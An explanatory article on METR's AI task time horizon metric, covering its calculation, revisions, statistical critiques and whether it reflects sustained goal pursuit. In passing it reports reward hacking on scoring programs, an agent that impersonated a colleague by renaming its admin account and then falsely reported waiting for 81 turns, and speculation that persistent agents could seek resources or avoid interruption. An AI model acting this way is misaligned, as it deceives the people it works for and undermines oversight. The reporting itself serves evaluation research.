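# What AI task time horizons measure, and whether they track sustained open-ended goal pursuit

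## What is a task time horizon, and what would count as sustained goal pursuit?

A task time horizon measures an AI system's ability as an amount of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in its present form. The researchers worked at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how dangerous AI systems might become. They took 170 computing tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, had AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimated how long a task must take people before a given system fails half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. METR has since published figures for newer models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, put recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week.

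According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite the rise in METR's chart as a sign that machines will soon match skilled people at most things, while people worried about safety cite it as a sign of catastrophe. The time horizon does not directly measure whether an AI system can now pursue a goal for a week on its own. That narrower conclusion might be true, but it needs an argument.

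### What "a 50% horizon of X hours" means

One of METR's longer tasks is to speed up a Python program that tests trading strategies against past data. The program must run about thirty times faster, using custom code for a graphics processor, and still do everything it did before. METR rates this as eight hours of work for a skilled person. Another program checks the result.

METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. This means that, according to METR's fitted curve, the model has an even chance of completing a task of the kind METR uses if it takes a skilled person that long. On the same curve, the model has a less than even chance of completing a typical task as long as the eight-hour trading task. The error range on the estimate was wide, from under two hours to over twenty.

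"An even chance" describes a group of tasks and can mislead about any single one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results with questions and answers, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a 2026 METR note on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, explains that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean one can hand over any job shorter than X, because some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. He adds that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

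METR tests AI agents, each of which is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, describes the loop in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025. The model receives its instructions and the current state of its environment, reasons about what to do, and uses a tool to act, and then the cycle repeats. Some scaffolds have the model propose several actions, review them and pick the best. Weak models can't use this loop. GPT-2 fails completely in it, so METR had to test that model in other ways, such as with multiple-choice questions. For current models, METR starts six separate runs of each task and limits the time and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each run.

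### Three clocks

Discussions of how long an AI can work usually conflate three durations: how long a person would need for the task, how long the agent spends on it, and how long the agent maintains a goal. A time horizon is expressed only in terms of the first.

The reference person is a professional with about five years' experience who is new to the project. METR suggests picturing a new hire or freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so the figure needs careful interpretation even as a measure of human work.

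METR states on its page that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. They often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error, they have less to look up, and many of them write code faster. Rein said that on the longer tasks of 2025, which would fill a person's working day, an agent would take only about 10 to 50 actions, with a great deal of reasoning before each.

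In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic reports that only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted longer than 42 minutes, whereas METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly. METR's figure measures task difficulty rather than running time, and in Claude Code the model stops to ask questions and users interrupt it, which never happens in METR's tests. So 42 minutes is not a limit on what the model could do, though the gap shows how much a model's time horizon can differ from its running time in practice.

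Codesota's *Time Horizon*, a reference page on AI benchmarks, still mistakenly defines the measure as how long an agent can work autonomously before a human has to correct it. The page credits METR with the numbers.

Running time is a poor guide to how long an agent pursues a goal. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run took many steps and lasted 22 minutes, but useful work on the goal stopped early and the agent copied nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures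 can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may mean that something has gone wrong.

A doctoral student may hold the goal of finishing a thesis for four years, including long stretches spent on other things. But each run in METR's tests starts fresh with a written goal and ends when the agent finishes or hits a limit, so the agent cannot hold the goal for longer than the run. If agents are still several times faster than people on week-long tasks, an agent could reach a horizon of forty hours without ever having worked on one task for a full day.

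### A working definition of sustained goal pursuit

If the horizon is to count as evidence of sustained goal pursuit, the term needs a meaning of its own. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining information, keeping track of what depends on what, or recovering from trouble across many interactions. This is a good start, since it drops the idea that any single count of steps or hours makes a task long. But an agent could do all of that while following a detailed plan that someone else wrote. A fuller definition has five parts. An agent shows sustained goal pursuit to the extent that it:

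1. stays on course over a long running time, meaning days or weeks in which it goes on doing useful work and does not give up early, stall or repeat itself;
2. keeps the same goal throughout, so that what it is working towards at the end is what it was working towards at the start;
3. chooses its own subgoals when nobody has spelled out what success would look like;
4. judges whether it is making progress when feedback is slow, vague or missing;
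5. recovers from errors, including old ones on which it has since built other work.

All five parts concern behaviour, and the definition leaves open whether an agent wants anything. The parts are also matters of degree, and an agent can improve at one without improving at the others. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1 according to what went wrong. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 had repeated an action that was already failing, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 had abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1 therefore appears to have been better at recovering from errors and worse at staying on course, a difference that a single horizon figure would not show. The comparison is not quite fair to o1, because it succeeded at more tasks and the ones it failed were harder. Both models are also now old.

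Recovery is listed separately because an agent can notice an error without acting on it. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original mistake, which typically came less than a fifth of the way in. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The study helps describe how long runs go wrong, but it cannot show how often agents recover because the sample contains only failures. A language model also did the sorting.

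Choosing subgoals and judging progress are the parts of sustained goal pursuit furthest from what METR's standard tasks require, because those tasks come with instructions and a scoring program. Rein remarked that much of the challenge in the real world is working out what one should be doing, and that one of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, partly because a program scores them all. METR has since tried less structured work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task in the update was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

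### Two readings of a rising horizon

Many people take a rising horizon as evidence of growing persistence, and their argument is serious. A task that takes a person many hours usually takes that long because its steps depend on each other. METR accordingly does not count solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split the work. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that loses track of what it has done will fail at this. On this view, nobody can get through a week of dependent steps without keeping the goal, staying on course and recovering from errors, so the horizon must track those abilities at least roughly.

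The original paper gives this some support. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, and at least the first two sound like parts of sustained pursuit. Rein explained that the measure began as a response to a puzzle, which was that models could answer olympiad mathematics questions yet struggled with errands not much harder than booking a flight. By timing only people who already have the relevant expertise, METR hoped to take expertise out of the measure and get "closer to something like agency more broadly". He called this an open area and said he did not want to over-claim. Benjamin Todd goes further. He argues that real jobs involve working out what needs doing, coordinating with others and seeing projects through over weeks, which AI has been very bad at, and he takes the graph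 to suggest that this is about to change.

The rival reading is that the horizon tracks skill at difficult, well-specified technical work. METR's own descriptions tend to support this reading. Its page calls the horizon a measure of a task's difficulty, and Cotra, a METR staff member, explains it the same way in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Some tasks take a long time mainly because they require knowledge. Rein's example is finding two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old method of scrambling data. The hard part is knowing which published attacks apply and how to adapt them, and he said the task requires expertise more than a long series of actions.

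Outside critics also question the choice of tasks. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objects that the study covers only technical and reasoning tasks, so a month-long horizon would not mean AI could do a month's work in every job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the horizon measures performance on a benchmark, while real work is far messier.

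Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent completes a long task the way a person does. A programmer who spends eight hours speeding up the trading program has to keep her aim in mind all day while she tries things, forgets some of them and goes back. If the agent has to do something similar, its success is evidence of similar abilities. But if it already knows how such code should look and writes most of it in the first few actions, the eight hours reflect the programmer's difficulties and are little evidence of the agent's persistence. METR's remark that agents often write code in one go suggests that this happens at least some of the time, though the debugging example suggests that it doesn't always. Both readings could be right about different tasks in the same set, and the average would not show the mixture.

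Even if the persistence reading is correct, METR's design also limits what a high horizon can show. The standard tasks supply the goal and a definite test of success, so they provide little evidence about choosing subgoals or judging progress without feedback. They can provide some evidence about staying on course, keeping a goal and recovering from errors, but only over the hours that a run lasts. Kwa says that the meaning of a three-year horizon is undefined. It might mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual guidance or with none, and METR's tasks at the time involved no interaction with a person that could settle which.

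The difference matters for instrumental reasoning, or choosing an action because it helps reach some further goal. An agent that holds one goal for weeks may find that gathering resources or avoiding interruption helps with almost anything it is trying to do. Either would be much less useful to an agent that finishes a hard job in an hour and stops.

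## How is a time horizon calculated, and how fast is it rising?

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's results on tasks whose human completion times METR has measured or estimated. Since 2025, METR has revised the task set twice and corrected one mistake in the curve fitting. Changes like these can move a model's published horizon by hours.

### The tasks and their human times

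Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST, a varied set of software tasks, supplied 97 of them, ranging from one minute to 30 hours of human work. One, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes, is to infer from example files how to convert one data format into another and write a Python script that does it. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each set at eight hours. One is to repair a language model with scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The researchers wrote the other 66 tasks, single steps of one to 30 seconds, so that they could also measure models from before 2023. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files called run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md.

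Between these extremes, the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project, such as configuring a common package, take about ten minutes. The shortest jobs worth paying for on their own take about an hour.

METR hired professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and told them to work as fast as they could. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and only those count towards a task's length.

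A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and it suits a method that later uses ratios of times. RE-Bench tasks are an exception because their length is eight hours by design. The study had no human times to use for 21 HCAST tasks, so it relied on researchers' estimates.

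### From agent runs to a curve

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The main test then involves about a thousand runs. These should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need repair, so the whole process usually takes one or two weeks. In the original study, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task, compared with about six now.

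Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark that represents human performance. On a RE-Bench task, the pass mark is the average score people reached in runs of seven to nine hours.

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs by hand, by keyword search and with language models. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough token budget, because an agent that runs out of tokens may fail a task it could have finished.

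METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task the agent attempted. It fits an S-shaped curve to them:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task and S(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success. The other two numbers, h and β, come from the fit. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and S(t) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of β(log h − log t).

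The curve is easier to follow in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal (h/t)^β, so doubling the length of a task halves them if β is 1 and quarters them if β is 2.

Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of sixteen when the tasks are sixteen times longer, so β is 1. Since the odds are 4 to 1 at half an hour, h is four times half an hour, or two hours.

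Suppose the agent also attempts some two-hour tasks and passes 40 percent of them, instead of the 50 percent the curve predicts. No curve of this shape goes through all three points. METR's method, maximum likelihood, picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. If the three groups of tasks count equally, β stays very close to 1 and the horizon falls to about 1 hour 41 minutes, even though the agent may never have attempted a task of that length.

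Another agent could have the same two-hour horizon and a β of 2. It would pass about 94% of half-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. The two agents would be very different to work with, which is one reason METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

### Weights and error ranges

Many tasks come in families of close variants, and an agent that can do one variant can often do the rest. Kwa and colleagues therefore divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

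The error ranges come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample used. The researchers draw task families at random, allowing repeats, then draw tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. They fit the curve to the resampled data and calculate the horizon. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the error range covers the middle 95 percent of the results.

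This captures the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a set that happened to contain easier ones would give a higher horizon. But such a set would raise the horizons of nearly all models at once, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

The bootstrap doesn't account for errors in the human times. In March 2026, METR calculated that about 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times likely include many whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One attempted correction lowered these models' 50% horizons by around 30 percent, though METR couldn't rule out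 a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

### The first doubling time

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line here means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Between 2019 and early 2025 it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with an error range of 166 to 240 days. The models at the end of the period were above the line, which suggested that growth had sped up in 2024.

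The measured rate depends partly on which tasks are used. As a check, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to real open-source software. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from how task times were labeled. The SWE-bench times are for programmers who know the code well, and they may be especially low for the easier tasks. That would exaggerate the gap in length between easy and hard tasks and make progress look faster than it was.

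Two increases in time horizon by the same factor may also reflect different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are barely easier for AI than thirty-minute tasks, so a model's time horizon can rise from two minutes to thirty without the model improving much.

### TH1.1: a longer set of tasks

By the end of 2025 the best models were passing most of the original tasks, and METR had few long ones to tell them apart. In January 2026 it introduced TH1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the alterations and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the times for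 the other 26 are estimates.

METR retested 14 models on the new set. The table shows the 50% horizons of five of them in minutes, with error ranges in brackets.

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

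The ranges for the strongest models narrowed. For Opus 4.5, the upper end went from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Every new estimate in the table lies within its old range, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by more than half even though the model was the same.

METR had changed both the tasks and the software it used to run them, moving to a system called Inspect. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and new software. Some estimates changed noticeably, with o3 going from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models scored almost the same in both. METR attributes most of the change in the horizons to the new tasks and to chance.

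The revision makes growth look faster because it lowered the figure for GPT-4, the oldest model in the table, and raised the figures for the other four, with the largest increase for GPT-5. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1.0 to 131 days on TH1.1, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old figures for the earliest models instead of testing them again.

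METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Some of the apparent acceleration between the two versions therefore comes from the change in tasks. That change can't explain all of the acceleration, because the original tasks alone gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024 onwards, far shorter than the long-run seven months.

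### The correction of March 2026

In February 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later it found a mistake in its calculation and lowered the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The mistake was in the regularisation, a common technique that discourages a statistical fit from taking extreme values. METR had meant to choose the h and β that best matched the data, but its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, so the fit favoured a small β, and so a shallow curve. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve stays above 50 percent until near the end of the set. If that curve slopes down too gently, it crosses 50 percent at too long a task length, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the same flattening tends to make the horizon too short.

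METR removed the penalty on 3 March. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older models' horizons less. The error was modest compared with the range for Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours after the correction.

The episode led METR to test its other choices, and some of the results are odd. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes. The standard curve can hardly fit these failures without sloping gently along its whole length, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

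Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A version of the standard curve with the same slope, β, for every model predicted best, so fitting a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

A few tasks can affect the horizon estimate as much as the curve does. About 15 percent of the 228 TH1.1 tasks are public, including all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40 percent, from about twelve hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. It passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers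 the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation.

### Running out of long tasks

The figures for Opus 4.6 are so sensitive because METR had nearly run out of tasks that the model couldn't do. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

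A horizon is well measured when an agent has attempted many tasks shorter than it and many longer. Near the longest tasks in the set, the right-hand side of the curve depends on only a handful of tasks. If a bootstrap sample leaves out the ones the agent failed, the curve hardly falls within the data and crosses 50 percent at a length beyond any task in the set. This is how the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 could reach 66 hours when no task was longer than 30 hours.

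The time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was too long for METR to give an ordinary estimate. In May 2026 METR reported that an early version had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the set were 16 hours or longer. When METR added the model to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

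Because of this saturation, a model with a true horizon of 20 hours and one with a true horizon of 60 hours might get nearly identical results on TH1.1. A flat line on the chart from May onwards would therefore not have been evidence of a slowdown, and a sudden jump might have come from one or two tasks.

### TH2 and the pace in late 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next set of measurements, based on TH2, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The researchers found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

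Longer tasks remove the ceiling, but it is harder to establish how long they take humans. Measuring a 40-hour task directly takes a professional a full week, and roughly half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed and so gave no usable time. The times can be estimated instead, but if estimates for week-long tasks are as accurate as METR found its earlier ones to be, a task estimated at 40 hours has about an 80 percent chance of taking between 10 and 160 hours.

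The news reports give recent models such as GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a human work week, which fits the earlier trend. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, and three doublings in about a year is one every four months. This is a rough estimate across different sets of tasks, but it is close to the 131-day doubling time that METR calculated for the period since 2023. Newsroom America also gives a doubling time of four months, but attributes it to the original chart, for which METR's long-run figure was seven months.

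Forecasts have tended to underestimate how fast time horizons rise. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching that from 40 hours, a work week, takes about two doublings, which at four months each would put it in mid-2027. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40. By March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours, at least for software tasks like METR's.

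*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This widened the horizons' error ranges by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that many people fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest. METR's correction for noise lowers the horizons, and nobody has yet shown what the net effect of the two adjustments would be.

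The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. This is at least partly because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the number of months between doublings stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced an error of that kind by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those for the easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Checking this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

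## Is human completion time a measure of length or of difficulty?

A job can take a skilled person eight hours because it has many steps, each depending on the last, or because it has one hard step that takes most of the day to work out. Or the person may be new to the code and spend hours reading it before making a change that its regular maintainer would have made in twenty minutes. METR records eight hours in every case, and a time horizon averages over all of them. Only the first kind of job clearly requires keeping to a goal and recovering from earlier errors.

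METR at first leaned towards the many-steps explanation. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the original paper, it remarked that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. This was a fair description of agents in early 2025. Whether horizons have risen since then because agents got better at stringing actions together depends partly on what the tasks demand.

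### What the rule against splitting guarantees

METR's rule that a task must not split trivially into independent pieces excludes the thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR points out that it also excludes searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts. To do the tasks that remain, a worker must know at least some of what the earlier work found.

But a task can be impossible to divide without having many steps, so the rule ensures some dependence between the parts of a task but not a long chain of them. The modified MD5 task easily satisfies the rule, because ten people would not find the right published attack ten times faster than one. Proving a difficult theorem would too, even if the proof fits on a page.

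It also doesn't settle how an agent gets through the chain. In METR's debugging example, an agent that recognises the underlying fault early may make one repair that also removes the later problems.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains in ability

METR's fitted curve assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a family of methods from exam design. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is, using only the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their fuller version,

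log(odds of success) = α − βθ

where α is the AI model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is a slope that all the models share. The difficulty θ is then the sum of three things: a value f(T) that depends on the task's human time T, an adjustment for the task's family, and an adjustment for the individual task. For f they used a spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces that can bend wherever the data require. They imposed only the condition that it never falls.

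Over most of the range, f is close to the straight line that METR assumes, but it is nearly flat between about two and thirty minutes. This may be partly because people spend some of those minutes reading instructions and getting oriented, which takes an AI little effort, though Nguyen and Fithian did not test this explanation.

Ignoring the variation between tasks of equal length, a model's 50% horizon is the human time at which f(T) equals α/β. A slight increase in ability therefore lengthens the horizon a lot on the flat stretch of f, but much more ability is needed where f is steep. This makes going from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. By Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, models with four-minute and fifteen-minute horizons have similar chances of success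 on tasks of every length.

This mostly changes the estimates for models from GPT-4's generation, some of which now have horizons outside METR's original 95 percent error ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding gives no particular reason to distrust the recent estimates. It does weaken forecasts, because tasks longer than thirty hours may not continue the straight line. If week-long tasks proved barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, a modest improvement could take the horizon from two days to a week. If they proved much harder, the horizon would barely move even as models improved.

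Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability estimates, α, directly. When rescaled to fit METR's axis, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were further from METR's. METR's chart can therefore be read as a chart of ability at METR's tasks, with its axis labeled in hours. The close match is partly luck, because it would have been worse if f were more curved.

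The same data suggest that human time leaves out much of what determines whether an agent succeeds. An agent's repeated runs at a task all pass or all fail in 83 percent of cases. The share would be about 60 percent if a task's human time fixed the chance of success and every run were independent. An agent usually either can or can't do a particular task, and it may be able to do one task but not another of the same length. This looks more like a difference in what the tasks require than like random slips building up over a long job, although some tasks may simply offer more chances to slip. Moss (2026) makes the related point in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's horizon describes only a task of typical difficulty for its length.

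Human time is still a strong predictor on METR's tasks over the whole range, from seconds to many hours, according to Nguyen and Fithian. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI lets us read equal distances on a chart as equal gains in capability. No unit of AI capability works like a degree Celsius, which is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. If horizons double every four months, they are doubling in human hours, but ability could be growing at a steady, rising or falling rate.

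### Half an hour of human work with almost no running time

A direct way to separate difficulty from running time is to make a model answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. Researchers did this with GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of questions, including number puzzles, contest mathematics, graduate-level science, and records of another AI's actions that might contain sabotage. On 31 of the sets, the model's whole answer was a single token.

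Astra got at least 98 percent right on ten of the sets, which left too few failures to locate a 50% point. A fit to the real single-token results gave 2.5 hours, with an upper limit far beyond the longest question. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting two to 96 hours and counted them all as failures, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour. They concluded that the true figure was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. GPT-5.5 had scored about three minutes on the same suite.

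The figure could be too low or too high. One critic objected that the results don't show that Astra would fail every task of two to four hours, and that its success rate on those tasks might be 60 percent. On the other hand, where separate horizons could be calculated for individual task sets, they ranged from about 15 seconds, for a number puzzle called KenKen, to 2.6 hours, for spotting sabotage, with a median of only two or three minutes.

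Even the low estimates are evidence against treating human completion time as a measure of persistence. A model that answers in one token doesn't have to stay on course, go back to earlier mistakes, or keep a goal in view while it does other things. Dependent steps make less difference than one might expect. One problem set had chains of up to ten lookups, each depending on the previous answer, and Astra got all of them right. It did this inside the network, in far less time than a person would need to write down the first answer.

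Astra's score on contest mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, from 77 percent, when the researchers added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. The count included no working, so the gain presumably came from the extra computation that the longer input allowed. This is some evidence that hard questions need more computation, but that computation doesn't amount to pursuing a goal over time.

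Tasks that take days are different, because an agent can't know what a program will do with real data until it runs the program, and it can't repair a failure it hasn't seen yet. The news reports put Astra's ordinary horizon, with written reasoning and tools, at about forty hours, which is 60 to 160 times the estimate without reasoning. The two figures come from different tasks, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that very little of a week-long task fits into a single answer and that the rest has to be done through a sequence of thinking and acting.

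It is less clear how long that sequence must be, and the required length may be falling. Suppose, very crudely, that an agent could build a forty-hour job from pieces as large as those it can do without written reasoning. It would need 800 three-minute pieces, but only 120 twenty-minute pieces. METR's figure can therefore rise by the same amount whether an agent keeps going for more steps or accomplishes more in each step.

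### Whose hours?

The third reason a job can take a long time is that the worker doesn't know the project. Kwa and colleagues measured this on a small number of issues from METR's code. Outside contractors took five to eighteen times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. At those ratios, a repair that takes a maintainer twenty minutes would take a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours, and METR's usual procedure would record the contractor's time.

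The comparison is fair as a test because the agent is new to the project too. But a newcomer spends much of the additional time reading, and an agent reads very fast. If the newcomer spends five of the six hours learning how the code fits together, an agent that succeeds has shown it can absorb unfamiliar code, perhaps in minutes.

The same ratios would convert a forty-hour horizon to two to eight hours of a maintainer's work, which is almost certainly too low. Part of a newcomer's reading takes about the same time whether the change itself takes ten minutes or two days, so the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer. This fixed reading time would also affect the growth rate, since it makes up a larger share of a two-hour task than of a forty-hour one.

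People with similar backgrounds also work at different speeds. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for an error of that size, which would turn a forty-hour horizon into about 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time hardly moved, so changing who does the timing affects the trend much less than it affects the description of a horizon as "a week's work."

Adjusting human completion times for failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler also did, makes it even less clear whether those times measure length or difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assigns a task a longer time when fewer people succeed at it. For a set of computer tasks that people completed 72 percent of the time, METR divided the human times by 0.72.

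The consequences are clearest for the AIME, an American mathematics contest with fifteen questions in three hours. METR assumed that the longest question, which is the last one, needs five times as much time as the shortest, or about 24 minutes. It also assumed that a strong contestant has a 10 percent chance of getting that question right. Dividing 24 minutes by 10 percent gives a length of about four hours. This is a sensible measure of difficulty, but no contestant works on the question for that long, because the whole exam lasts three hours.

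### Where human time predicts AI success poorly

METR's comparison across fields drew on nine existing benchmarks. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Tasks that take a person an hour therefore varied widely in difficulty for the models, depending on the field. Poor tools may explain some of the gap, since an analysis of one screen-based benchmark traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with how long a job takes.

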